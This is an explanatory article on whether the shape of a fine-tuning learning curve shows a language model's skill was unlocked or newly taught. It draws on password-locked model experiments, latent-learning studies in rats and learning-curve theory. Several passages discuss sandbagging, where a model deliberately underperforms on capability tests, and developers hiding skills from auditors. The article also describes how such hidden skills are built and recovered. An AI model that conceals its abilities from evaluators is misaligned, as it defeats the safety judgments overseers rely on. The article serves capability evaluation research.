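# What the shape of a fine-tuning learning curve says about whether a skill was unlocked or taught

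## What does a fine-tuning learning curve show, and what is read from its shape?

A fine-tuning learning curve plots how well a language model performs a task against the number of examples used to train it further. Evaluators, the people who test what AI models can do, often use the curve's shape to judge whether this training taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had. Many of them read an early jump that soon levels off as a sign that the skill was already there, and a long, steady climb as a sign that the examples are teaching it.

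A language model is a program that produces text, and it acquires most of its abilities in a first round of training on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. In the simplest kind, each example is a demonstration, which pairs an instance of the task with a worked answer to imitate. For example, to fine-tune a model to repair faulty programs, someone collects faulty programs with their corrected versions. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it is more likely to produce corrections like those.

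Testers score the model only on held-out problems, which they set aside before training, because a model can memorise its training examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used half of each task's problems to build the models under study, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. It used another 30% for fine-tuning and the remaining 20% for testing. The score was the share of test problems the model got right.

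### A low score has two explanations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. AI developers run these tests especially for dangerous skills, such as giving useful help with a weapon, and rely on the results when deciding whether to train a model further or release it. The method that takes the least work is to give the model a text input, called a prompt, and grade its answer.

Suppose a model scores 20% (an invented figure) on a chemistry test under the best prompt its evaluators have found. The model may be unable to do the chemistry, or it may have the skill but need a prompt that nobody has tried yet. The second possibility is real. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also consider deliberate concealment, where a developer hides a model's skills from an auditor, or where a capable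 model deliberately underperforms on tests, known as sandbagging.

A latent skill is one that a model has but does not show under the prompts tried so far. Getting the model to show it is called elicitation, or unlocking, while teaching is training that gives the model a skill it did not have. The starting score cannot separate the two cases because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a latent skill and an absent one can look identical in the model's behaviour before training.

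Greenblatt and colleagues define what it means for a model to have a skill that it does not show, though they call their definitions informal because they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a skill if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the skill if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the skill. Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because any model able to look up a word could then pass.

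Under these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model has the skill, but failed prompts can't prove that it lacks it, because a better prompt might exist that nobody has found. Fine-tuning lets evaluators train the model directly toward good answers instead of searching for the right wording.

Greenblatt and colleagues define possessing a skill by what prompts can get a model to do, and they note that this definition leaves out skills that fine-tuning could easily bring out. If a model does well after fine-tuning on ten demonstrations, but no reasonable prompt would ever get it to do well, then by this definition it never possessed the skill. So an evaluator who sees a fast jump in the learning curve and concludes that the model possessed the skill is assuming that a suitable prompt exists, and the curve alone does not provide that prompt.

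Evaluators care about the number of examples because anyone with a copy of the model's parameters may be able to fine-tune it. Donoway and colleagues argue that a latent skill may take so little data and computing to bring out that people with few resources can do it, while teaching a new skill takes more of both, in more predictable amounts. Two models that both score 20% on the chemistry test could therefore pose quite different risks. A person might need only a few dozen worked answers and an afternoon to bring out the skill in the first model, but thousands of correct answers from someone who already knows the chemistry to teach it to the second. An evaluator who mistakes the first model for the second will underestimate the danger of releasing it.

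### What the curve plots

To draw a learning curve, an evaluator fine-tunes separate copies of the same starting model on, say, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, and gives every copy the same held-out test. The curve plots test score against the number of distinct training examples.

The number of training examples is different from the amount of training. A training step is one adjustment of the parameters, usually computed from a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. In an invented case with batches of four, 16 examples make four steps per epoch, so 50 epochs take 200 steps. A single epoch over 800 examples also takes 200 steps. The two runs use about the same amount of computation, but the first is plotted at 16 on the horizontal axis and the second at 800.

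In practice, the gap between the two counts can be large. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training for many epochs worked best in their experiments, so a point on their curves marked as a handful of demonstrations reflects many passes over them. The repetition adds no new worked answers, so if the score still leaps, those few examples contained whatever the model needed from outside. A graph of score against training steps within one run is often called a "learning curve" too, but a jump on that graph can mean only that the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was high.

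### Two idealised shapes

In this invented example, a model is tested on two skills, A and B. It starts at 20% on both, and its ceiling, the best score it can reach, is 80% on both.

| Distinct examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 20% | 55% | 74% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Skill B | 20% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 48% | 56% |

The score on skill A jumps and levels off. A convenient measure is the gap recovered, the share of the distance between starting score and ceiling that fine-tuning has closed:

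$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{starting score}}$$

With 16 examples, skill A has recovered (74 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 90%, of the gap. Skill B has recovered 20% with 16 examples and only 60% with 1,024.

From four examples on, skill B gains four points each time the number of examples doubles. This gain is log-linear, with score = 16 + 4 log₂(n), where n is the number of examples. If the trend held, skill B would need about 23,000 examples to reach the 74% that skill A reached with 16. The two skills differ in sample efficiency, meaning how few distinct examples a model needs to reach a given score.

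The two shapes apply to curves drawn on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for doublings of the number of examples. On that axis, skill A's curve flattens early, while skill B's is a straight line from four examples on. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of examples, skill B's curve also seems to rise steeply and then flatten, because 20 of its 36 points of gain come in the first sixteenth of the axis.

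If a held-out score jumps within tens of distinct examples and levels off near the ceiling, we infer that the model had the skill before fine-tuning. If the score instead gains about the same number of points with each doubling of the data, we infer that the examples are teaching the skill.

Inferring from a jump in the curve that a skill was latent assumes both that latent skills produce jumps and that skills the model lacks seldom do. The second assumption fails for a secret code with eight symbols. Eight examples, one per symbol, contain everything there is to learn, so a model that had never seen the code could still produce a curve like skill A's. Inferring from a slow rise that a skill was taught assumes that a skill the model already has seldom takes thousands of examples to surface.

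Donoway and colleagues refer to an empirical observation that elicitation and teaching scale in qualitatively different ways as the data grow. But they warn that standard measures, such as accuracy and sample requirements, do not cleanly distinguish the two, since either process can raise a score when the data increase. They propose counting bits instead, using excess description length, which estimates how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

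### The same inference in a maze

Psychologists drew this kind of conclusion from learning curves long before anyone fine-tuned a model. In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment on hungry rats in a maze. According to an influential view at the time, animals learn only when their actions are rewarded, so a rat that finds nothing at the end of a maze should learn nothing about the route.

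Each rat ran the maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onward. The experimenters counted wrong turns. In *Studying Cognitive Phenomena With Behaviorist Techniques*, Ormrod (2008) explains that the reward theory predicted no progress in the third group until day 11, then the same gradual improvement that the always-fed rats had shown in their first days.

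UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, an online teaching text, describes the third group's results day by day. On day 7 that group and the never-fed rats were both at about 20 errors, and the always-fed rats were doing better. On day 11 the two unfed groups still looked alike, as expected, because the third group got food only at the end of that day's run. On day 12 the third group's errors dropped to about the level of the always-fed rats. The never-fed rats stayed above 15 errors for the rest of the period that UCF describes. (The averages in the original graph include a constant multiplier, so these figures are useful for comparing groups but are not literal counts of wrong turns.) In Ormrod's account, the late-fed rats went on to overtake the always-fed ones.

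The always-fed group makes the result convincing because it shows how slowly rats learned this maze when they started from nothing with food on offer. A single rewarded run did not bring those rats anywhere near the level that the third group reached overnight, so the third group must have learned something during its ten days without food. Tolman called this latent learning and took it to be a mental map of the maze. The learning was not wholly latent, since the unfed rats also improved somewhat, according to Ormrod. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure, also shows the never-fed group improving slightly over the 17 days.

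Researchers disputed the interpretation of these experiments for decades. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed two persistent errors: that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reward, and that behaviourist theories could not explain the results. Jonson (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested one behaviourist account, in which rats tire of blind alleys and avoid them, and also spend more time on the true path than off it. The unfed days still matter in this account, but the rats don't need a mental map of the maze.

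So the sudden drop was good evidence of when the rats had learned, but much weaker evidence of what they had learned. Similarly, when a language model's score rises sharply after a dozen demonstrations, the model already had something useful, but that may have been the whole skill or only most of its parts, with the demonstrations supplying the rest.

Evaluators also face two difficulties that Tolman and Honzik did not. First, a demonstration contains a worked answer, so it can teach a skill while unlocking it, whereas food at the end of a maze gives no information about which way to turn at each junction. Second, Tolman and Honzik knew what ordinary learning in their maze looked like because they had watched one group do it, but an evaluator with a single large model usually has no second copy known to lack the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this second difficulty about earlier work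 in which fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, where it was not necessarily clear whether the fine-tuning had brought out hidden skills or retaught lost ones.

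## Why would bringing out a skill take few examples and teaching one take many?

A demonstration can show a model which of its existing ways of responding the task calls for, or it can supply knowledge the model lacks. Indicating an existing way of responding takes little information, even if the response itself is complicated to produce. New knowledge usually has to be supplied piece by piece, and the model doesn't learn a piece that no example contains. The usual reading of learning curves relies on this difference.

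### Choosing among answers the model can already give

Donoway and colleagues point out that the right reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. A model that can already produce all three needs training examples only to show it which kind of reply to give, not to teach it arithmetic, and one worked answer may be enough for that.

Suppose a model has m candidate ways to respond and treats them as equally likely to be right. Singling one out takes log₂ m bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With m = 8, that is 3 bits, because three such questions narrow eight candidates to four, then two, then one. A single example can supply all 3 bits if only one candidate is compatible with it. Suppose the eight candidates on a chemistry test include a careful calculation,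 a quick guess, a refusal and a joke. A demonstration that works through the calculation rules out the other seven. Donoway and colleagues call such an example diagnostic.

A surprising yes-or-no label can provide far more than one bit, because the one-bit limit applies only to the average. Suppose that on some question one of the eight candidates gives "yes" and the other seven give "no". If the correct label is "yes", it eliminates seven candidates and provides all 3 bits. If the label is "no", it eliminates one candidate and provides only log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. A "yes" has a probability of one in eight, so the average is about 0.54 bits.

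The formal version of the argument by Donoway and colleagues is narrower. It assumes that the candidates divide evenly among the possible labels and that exactly one survives, which requires as many labels as candidates. A yes-or-no label can then separate only two candidates, and one such label can single out one of eight only if the split is uneven. Most demonstrations allow far more than two possible labels, because a worked answer may be hundreds of words long.

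Even without unusually informative labels, the number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidate ways of responding. If each example rules out half the candidates, 1,000 candidates take 10 examples and a million take 20, which is why evaluators look for the jump in score within the first few dozen. This also explains why the curve then levels off. Once the model has settled on the right way to respond, further examples only confirm that choice, so the score stays at the level that way of responding achieves.

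The argument describes an ideal learner that drops a candidate as soon as an example contradicts it. Fine-tuning changes the parameters gradually, so it may need many passes over the same few examples to have the same effect. The candidates also rarely start out equally likely. If the model gives a response a probability of one in a million, bringing it out takes about 20 bits of information, even if the model could carry it out perfectly.

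Several measurements suggest that a small amount of information can bring out much of a skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to 50% of the performance gap. If each parameter stores 16 bits, a hundred of them hold 1,600 bits, which is enough to pick out one response among a vast number but too little to store thousands of new facts. This limits how much training can write into the model, but not how many examples it takes to find the right values. *Bits That Count* addresses the number of examples more directly and claims that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

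Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how short a program can be and still get a given model to perform well. The model and standard software don't count towards the program's length, but everything else does, including any instructions, compressed examples or new parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models they tested started at between 2.6% and 29.6% accuracy. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

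A program that short could hardly teach a model arithmetic. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their methods to a smaller Olmo3 model with random parameters, the best score they could reach on the same problems was 1.1%, against 67.6% after pretraining (the first round of training on general text). So the short programs depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. For the smaller model, the very shortest programs worked by placing a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on a subset of the data did best at medium lengths. This supports the idea that selecting an existing skill takes little information, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning always finds a way to do it with that little.

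### Covering the pieces of a new skill

Teaching a skill takes more examples when the skill consists of many pieces and knowing one does not help with the next. Vocabulary is an example, since you cannot work out the French for "spoon" from the French for "bridge".

Suppose a skill has K equally common pieces and the model starts with none of them. Each training example contains one piece, each test question calls for one, and the model answers correctly if that piece appeared in training. Hutter proposed a model of this kind in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). The chance that one example misses a given piece is 1 − 1/K, so the chance that n examples all miss it is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/K) when K is large. The share of pieces that the model has seen, and therefore its score, is

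$$\text{share seen} = 1 - e^{-n/K}$$

With K = 500, the share is 3% after 16 examples, 40% after 256 and 87% after 1,024. Teaching is slow here, as expected, but the gain from each doubling varies. Going from 16 to 32 examples adds 3 points, while going from 256 to 512 adds 24. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is therefore S-shaped rather than straight, and it is steepest when the number of examples is near the number of pieces.

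A straight line appears when some pieces are much more common than others. Let the k-th most common piece have a frequency proportional to 1/k, so that the second appears half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. The frequencies must add up to 1, which gives

$$p_k = \frac{1}{k\,H_K}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K} \approx \ln K + 0.577$$

For K = 10,000, H_K is about 9.79, so the most common piece appears in about 10% of examples and the rarest in about one in 98,000.

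After n examples, piece k has appeared n·p_k times on average. As a rough cut-off, count a piece as learned once this average reaches 1, which happens for every k up to n/H_K. Test questions call for pieces at the same frequencies, so the score is the combined frequency of the learned pieces:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{H_K}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n/H_K}\right) \approx \frac{\ln(n/H_K) + 0.577}{H_K}$$

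Doubling n adds ln 2 to the numerator, which raises the score by ln 2/H_K = 0.693/9.79, or about 7 points. Each doubling adds the same amount because it brings in twice as many new pieces as the doubling before, but those pieces are about half as common.

The scores in the following table don't use the rough cut-off. Each score is the sum of every piece's frequency times its chance of having appeared. For the unequal pieces, dropping the cut-off raises the score by about six points and leaves the slope unchanged over most of the range.

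| Distinct examples | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pieces, equally common | 3% | 12% | 40% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 pieces, equally common | 0% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 10,000 pieces, frequency proportional to 1/k | 17% | 31% | 45% | 59% | 73% | 86% |

The bottom row nearly matches the gap recovered by skill B in the previous section's invented example. The number of pieces has little effect on the slope. With 100 pieces instead of 10,000, each doubling adds about 13 points, and with a million it adds about 5. So an evaluator can't tell from a gentle slope alone whether a skill has thousands of pieces or millions.

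If frequencies fall faster than 1/k, the errors follow a power law, so each doubling of the data removes the same percentage of the remaining errors. For frequencies proportional to 1/k^(1+α), *Learning Curve Theory* predicts that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, a doubling removes 29% of the errors. With α = 0.1 it removes only 6%, so over a modest range the curve is hard to distinguish from a log-linear one. In simulations, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted ones. Word frequencies in the opening of a book had α near 0, so the 1/k case is plausible for language tasks.

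Neural networks can learn in roughly this way, at least on a task built for the purpose. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained small networks from scratch on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three binary digits was odd or even, and the positions of those digits differed between subtasks. The kth most common subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4, and training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. As the training set grew, the average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly as a power law. But on any one subtask, the networks failed below a rough threshold of data and succeeded above it.

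Their theory also allows for pieces that take more than one example to learn. In the 1/k case, if each piece needs eight appearances instead of one, the whole line moves three doublings to the right and keeps its slope. A skill whose pieces each need many appearances can therefore seem not to improve over the first few dozen examples.

Other kinds of new skill produce curves with other shapes. Donoway and colleagues consider a task in which the model must see every concept at least once before it can generalise. With 500 equally common concepts, that takes about 3,400 examples on average, so the score would stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an S-shaped curve for data built from nested rules. The number of examples needed to reach the steepest part of the curve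 grows exponentially with the number of levels. A log-linear climb therefore fits one kind of teaching, in which the pieces are separate and their frequencies very unequal. An evaluator could check for this by counting how often different facts, commands or problem types occur in the training set.

### What pretraining does to the curve

The two arguments treat a skill as either wholly present or wholly absent, but real models often fall in between. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how large a head start pretraining gives. It compared models trained from scratch on Python code with models that were first pretrained on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and non-Python code, and then fine-tuned on Python.

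For each fine-tuned model, they asked how much more Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to predict held-out code equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that amount, or some 300 million characters. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

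$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements (this α is unrelated to the one in the coverage model). After pretraining on text, α was 0.18, so doubling the fine-tuning data raised the effective data by only about 13%. For a model trained from scratch, doubling the data doubles the effective data. After pretraining on text and other code, k was about eleven times as large and α was only 0.096, so a doubling added about 7%. The closer the pretraining was to the task, the larger the head start and the less each further doubling added, which is the pattern evaluators expect of a latent skill.

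Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula down to a single character of Python for a text-trained model the size of GPT-3. They estimated that pretraining alone would be worth about 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. They call the estimate speculative because it extrapolates to datasets five orders of magnitude smaller, and models two orders of magnitude larger, than those they tested.

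Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the head start came from the ordinary text itself rather than from the stray code that web text contains. To test this, they added Python amounting to 0.3% of the text. If about that amount of stray Python had explained the head start, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data increased 4.5 times. A model can thus learn a task quickly because it has related knowledge, even if it has seen very little of the task.

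Pretraining could also hinder learning. When fine-tuned on plentiful Python data, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch, and could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size would normally need. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. The finding concerns small models and very large datasets, but it means that a learning curve can rise slowly for reasons other than the difficulty of the task.

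These experiments show no sudden early drop in error. Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023), in *Cliff-Learning*, studied much smaller fine-tuning sets and found stretches where the error fell faster than any power law would allow, which they call cliff-learning. They note that even the smallest dataset used by Hernandez and colleagues, with more than 300,000 characters, may be too large to show such a drop.

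In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, to sort small photographs into ten classes. They left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. The error fell steeply to the human level with about a thousandth of the data that training from scratch would take.

Wang and colleagues then compared three CLIP models of increasing quality and found that the better models had steeper early drops in error. With large training sets, though, the curves for a given fine-tuning method had similar slopes for all three models, and when all of a model's parameters were fine-tuned, the late slope matched that of training from scratch. Pretraining mainly affected how far the error fell at the beginning. If language models behave the same way, most of the evidence about what a model had already learned is in the curve over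 the first few dozen examples, with little in the slope at thousands of examples.

A different pretrained image model produced no cliff with the same kind of linear classifier and the same photographs. With CLIP and a linear classifier, the learning curve was much closer to an ordinary power law when the task was to read house numbers. A useful pretrained model can therefore fail to produce a cliff because the training method does not make good use of it.

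*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that language models improved steadily with more fine-tuning examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches style and format. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted task accuracy as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling multiplied the score by a constant factor. With an invented factor of 1.09, a score of 40% would rise to 44%, 48% and 52% over three doublings, which would be hard to distinguish from a log-linear gain. They took the continued improvement as evidence that fine-tuning does more than bring out existing abilities. But their smallest nonzero training set had 100 examples, too many to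 show a jump within the first few dozen.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that how much information adaptation takes depends on the target score. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with 4,358 bits, while reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as much information for six more points. Even their largest programs did not substantially improve on that score. The same model may therefore need little instruction to reach a good score on a test and a great deal more to reach a slightly better one. On a learning curve, this would look like a jump followed by a slow climb.

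They also found that further training can reduce how much information a model later needs to do a task well. The pretrained Olmo3 model with 7 billion parameters needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Once its developers had finished training it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. That training included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the change. An evaluator who tests a model after such training will see a latent skill, but before it, the same skill would have looked more like a new one.

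More recent scaling laws for fine-tuning combine the early drop and the slow tail in one formula. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a power law with a floor, in which the loss falls rapidly with the first examples and then gradually approaches a level that more data cannot improve. The formula also includes a term for effective data transferred from other kinds of training examples. Since one smooth function covers both parts of the curve, a good fit does not show where unlocking ends and teaching begins. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) argues that fine-tuning differs substantially from pretraining, because data is limited and the model trains on the same samples repeatedly, and that existing formulas do not describe the resulting overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new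 ones.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a transfer gap, loosely the most that unlimited pretraining could in theory improve performance on a target task, and uses it as a guide to whether to collect more fine-tuning data or pretrain for longer. Under this measure, prior knowledge is a matter of degree.

### The same shapes from the opposite causes

The selection argument explains why a latent skill could surface quickly, but a model can pick up a simple new rule just as quickly, as with the eight-symbol code in the previous section. Wang and colleagues give an example where the learner must find a linear rule that multiplies each of five inputs by an unknown number and adds up the results. With noiseless data, a method that looks only for linear rules has a large error until it has five examples, and then its error drops to zero. The learner began with only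 the right assumption about what kind of rule to look for, and had to learn all five numbers from the examples.

On the same data, a learner that copies the answer from the most similar example improves slowly, along a power law. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast with neural networks learning a wavy surface that 25 measurements can in principle determine. With ordinary training, the networks improved along a power law. When training penalised rapid ripples, a penalty that suited the surface, they improved sharply, though not all at once, near 25 examples. The surface was equally new to the networks in both cases, and only the training method changed.

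Pretrained language models are good at picking up regularities, so many new rules may be simple for them. An invented company, for instance, might classify its invoices by the last digit of the customer number. No model could know this rule in advance, but a dozen examples might be enough to teach it. A jump in accuracy after so few examples would show that the model could already read numbers and apply a rule to them, but would not show whether it already knew this rule.

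A slow climb can also come from a latent skill with many parts. Suppose a model can already use 10,000 commands in a software library, but uses each one only after it appears in a training example. If the kth most common command has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the model's score will rise by about 7 points each time the number of examples doubles, as in the coverage model. The derivation depends only on which parts have appeared in training, so it holds whether an example teaches a part or only unlocks it.

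Smooth averages can hide this. In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, 500 abrupt transitions added up to one gradual curve. But their networks learned every subtask from scratch, so the result does not show how often latent skills surface one part at a time. When the parts have something in common, a few examples may unlock them all together. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) gives further reason for caution, because similar learning curves can result from too little data, a model too limited to represent the answer, or training that stopped too soon.

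A likelihood ratio can express how strong the curve is as evidence. It compares how often a given shape would appear if the skill were latent with how often it would appear if the skill were absent. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Early jump | Steady climb | Some other shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is latent | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Skill is absent | 10% | 70% | 20% |

An early jump is eight times as likely with a latent skill as with an absent one. To use the ratio, the evaluator multiplies it by the odds that seemed right before the experiment:

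$$\frac{P(\text{latent} \mid \text{jump})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{jump})} = \frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{latent})}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{latent})}{P(\text{absent})}$$

If an evaluator starts at even odds, a jump raises the odds that the skill was latent to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the developer had removed most of the relevant material from the pretraining data, the evaluator might start at 10% instead, and the same jump would raise the probability to 47%.

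The ratio also depends on the task. If the skill is a simple rule, a model without it might still produce a jump half the time. The ratio then falls from 8 to 1.6, and even odds rise to only a 62% chance that the skill was latent. In the table, a steady climb favours an absent skill by 7 to 1, which lowers even odds to a 12.5% chance that the skill was latent. If the task has thousands of separate parts, so that a latent skill would climb steadily half the time, that ratio drops to 1.4 and the chance of a latent skill is still 42%. A steady climb on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

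The table also leaves out the in-between case Hernandez and colleagues observed, where a model has related knowledge but not the skill itself. Suppose such a model would jump 60% of the time, and the evaluator initially considers all three cases equally likely. After a jump, the probabilities are 53% for the whole skill, 40% for related knowledge and 7% for neither.

Repeating the experiment adds less evidence than it seems to. Three runs with different random selections of 16 examples can show that the jump was not a fluke. But if the rule is easy, all three runs will jump, so the evaluator can't multiply three 8s together as if the runs were independent evidence. A second task that requires the same knowledge but has a different format and no simple shortcut would add more. Realistic figures for the table have to come from experiments on models already known to have or lack the skill.

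## What do the curves look like when it is known whether the skill was there?

To know whether a model has a skill before they fine-tune it, researchers can build one that has the skill and hides it. They can also try to train the skill away, or keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data. They then know what the learning curve ought to show.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

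To make a password-locked model, Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model that does a task well and a weak one that does it badly. For programming, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that they had fine-tuned to do better on the task. The weak one was the much smaller Pythia-1B, which they trained to imitate the strong model's answers so that it would at least attempt each problem.

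Both models then answer the same problems, and the answers go into one training set. Each strong answer follows a prompt with the password at the beginning and end. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Each weak answer follows a prompt with no password (20% of cases) or a wrong one (80%), so the model can't simply react to any unusual sentence. In symbols, the training set is

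$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ \text{weak}(x))\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ \text{strong}(x))\}$$

where x is a problem. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the larger model on this set teaches it to answer well when it sees the password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password then serves as the ceiling, and the score without it as the starting score. An evaluator with an ordinary model has to estimate the ceiling, but here both ends of the gap are known quantities.

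To test unlocking, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on problems with good worked answers, then counted how many held-out problems it solved. They left the password out of both steps. For programming and maths, they used worked answers from GPT-4 instead of the strong model's own, because a real evaluator wouldn't know which style of answer a model could imitate most easily.

They used five tasks. In four of them, the models wrote programs (3,837 problems), solved maths problems (12,500), explained what was wrong with a faulty program (3,726) and answered multiple-choice questions (15,439). The fifth was a toy task in which a small network applies simple functions to strings of digits. Each result is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

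On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Four to 512 is seven doublings, so these curves are nearly flat over most of their length on a logarithmic axis. The multiple-choice task, however, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

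One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so the demonstration must have selected an ability the model already had. This is the early jump that the usual reading predicts for a latent skill. But the experiment compared each locked model only with the same model given the password. It didn't include a model that had never been able to program, which would have been the equivalent of the always-fed rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze.

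The curves did not always level off at the ceiling. When the task was to explain faults in programs, the score rose quickly and then stopped well below what the model could do with the password. The locked model had learned this skill by imitating a strong model trained partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The reference explanations used as demonstrations led to worse results than the strong model's training had. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's explanations instead, the score came very close to the ceiling. Demonstrations from a weaker model also left the score too low on several tasks. An evaluator who takes the plateau as the limit of the model's ability may therefore underestimate the model because the demonstrations were poor.

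### What else came out with the skill

The learning curve for a latent skill with many parts could climb slowly if each part surfaced only after the model trained on an example of it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and testing them on the rest. In maths, demonstrations from one category of problem, or one level of difficulty, completely unlocked the others. Results on multiple-choice questions were more mixed and varied by subject. When they locked one model on both programming and maths, demonstrations of either also improved the other.

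Much the same happened when each part had its own password, even though one switch no longer controlled everything, as it does with a single password. The evidence here is a little weaker, because the separate locks worked less well and the models did somewhat better without the password than they should have. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that answering correctly in general is more salient to the model than answering correctly in a particular subject, such as biology. If so, a few examples can move the model from answering badly to answering well in every subject.

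They also tried to unlock the models without any demonstrations. In one method, expert iteration, the model wrote 640 answers in each round and then trained on the best 64. The model had to produce the good answers itself, and the only outside help was a judgement of which ones were right. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. The method did much worse in maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the model hardly ever wrote a correct solution that training could reward, whereas a single demonstration would have supplied one.

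Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested locks that are harder to undo in *The Elicitation Game*. An ordinary password-locked model learns only to write different answers when the password is missing. A circuit-broken model goes through a second round of training that also changes its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of model and notes that writing the opening of an answer for the model partly recovers the hidden skill without any training.

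Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with better prompts and with activation steering, which directly alters a model's internal numbers while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden skill in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's skill. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

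The programming result is a clear case of a latent skill. But successful fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that a few examples are enough, and a stronger lock may well require more.

### Skills that training seemed to remove

The opposite approach is to start with a model that shows a skill, train it until the skill disappears, and see how quickly the skill comes back. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this reverse fine-tuning. Its experiments include the comparison group that the password experiments lack.

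One experiment pretrained small networks of about 3 million parameters on several tasks, including counting how often the letter *a* appears in a string. It then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead, and finally trained them to count *a* again. The comparison was a network that had learned to count *b* from scratch and was then taught to count *a* for the first time.

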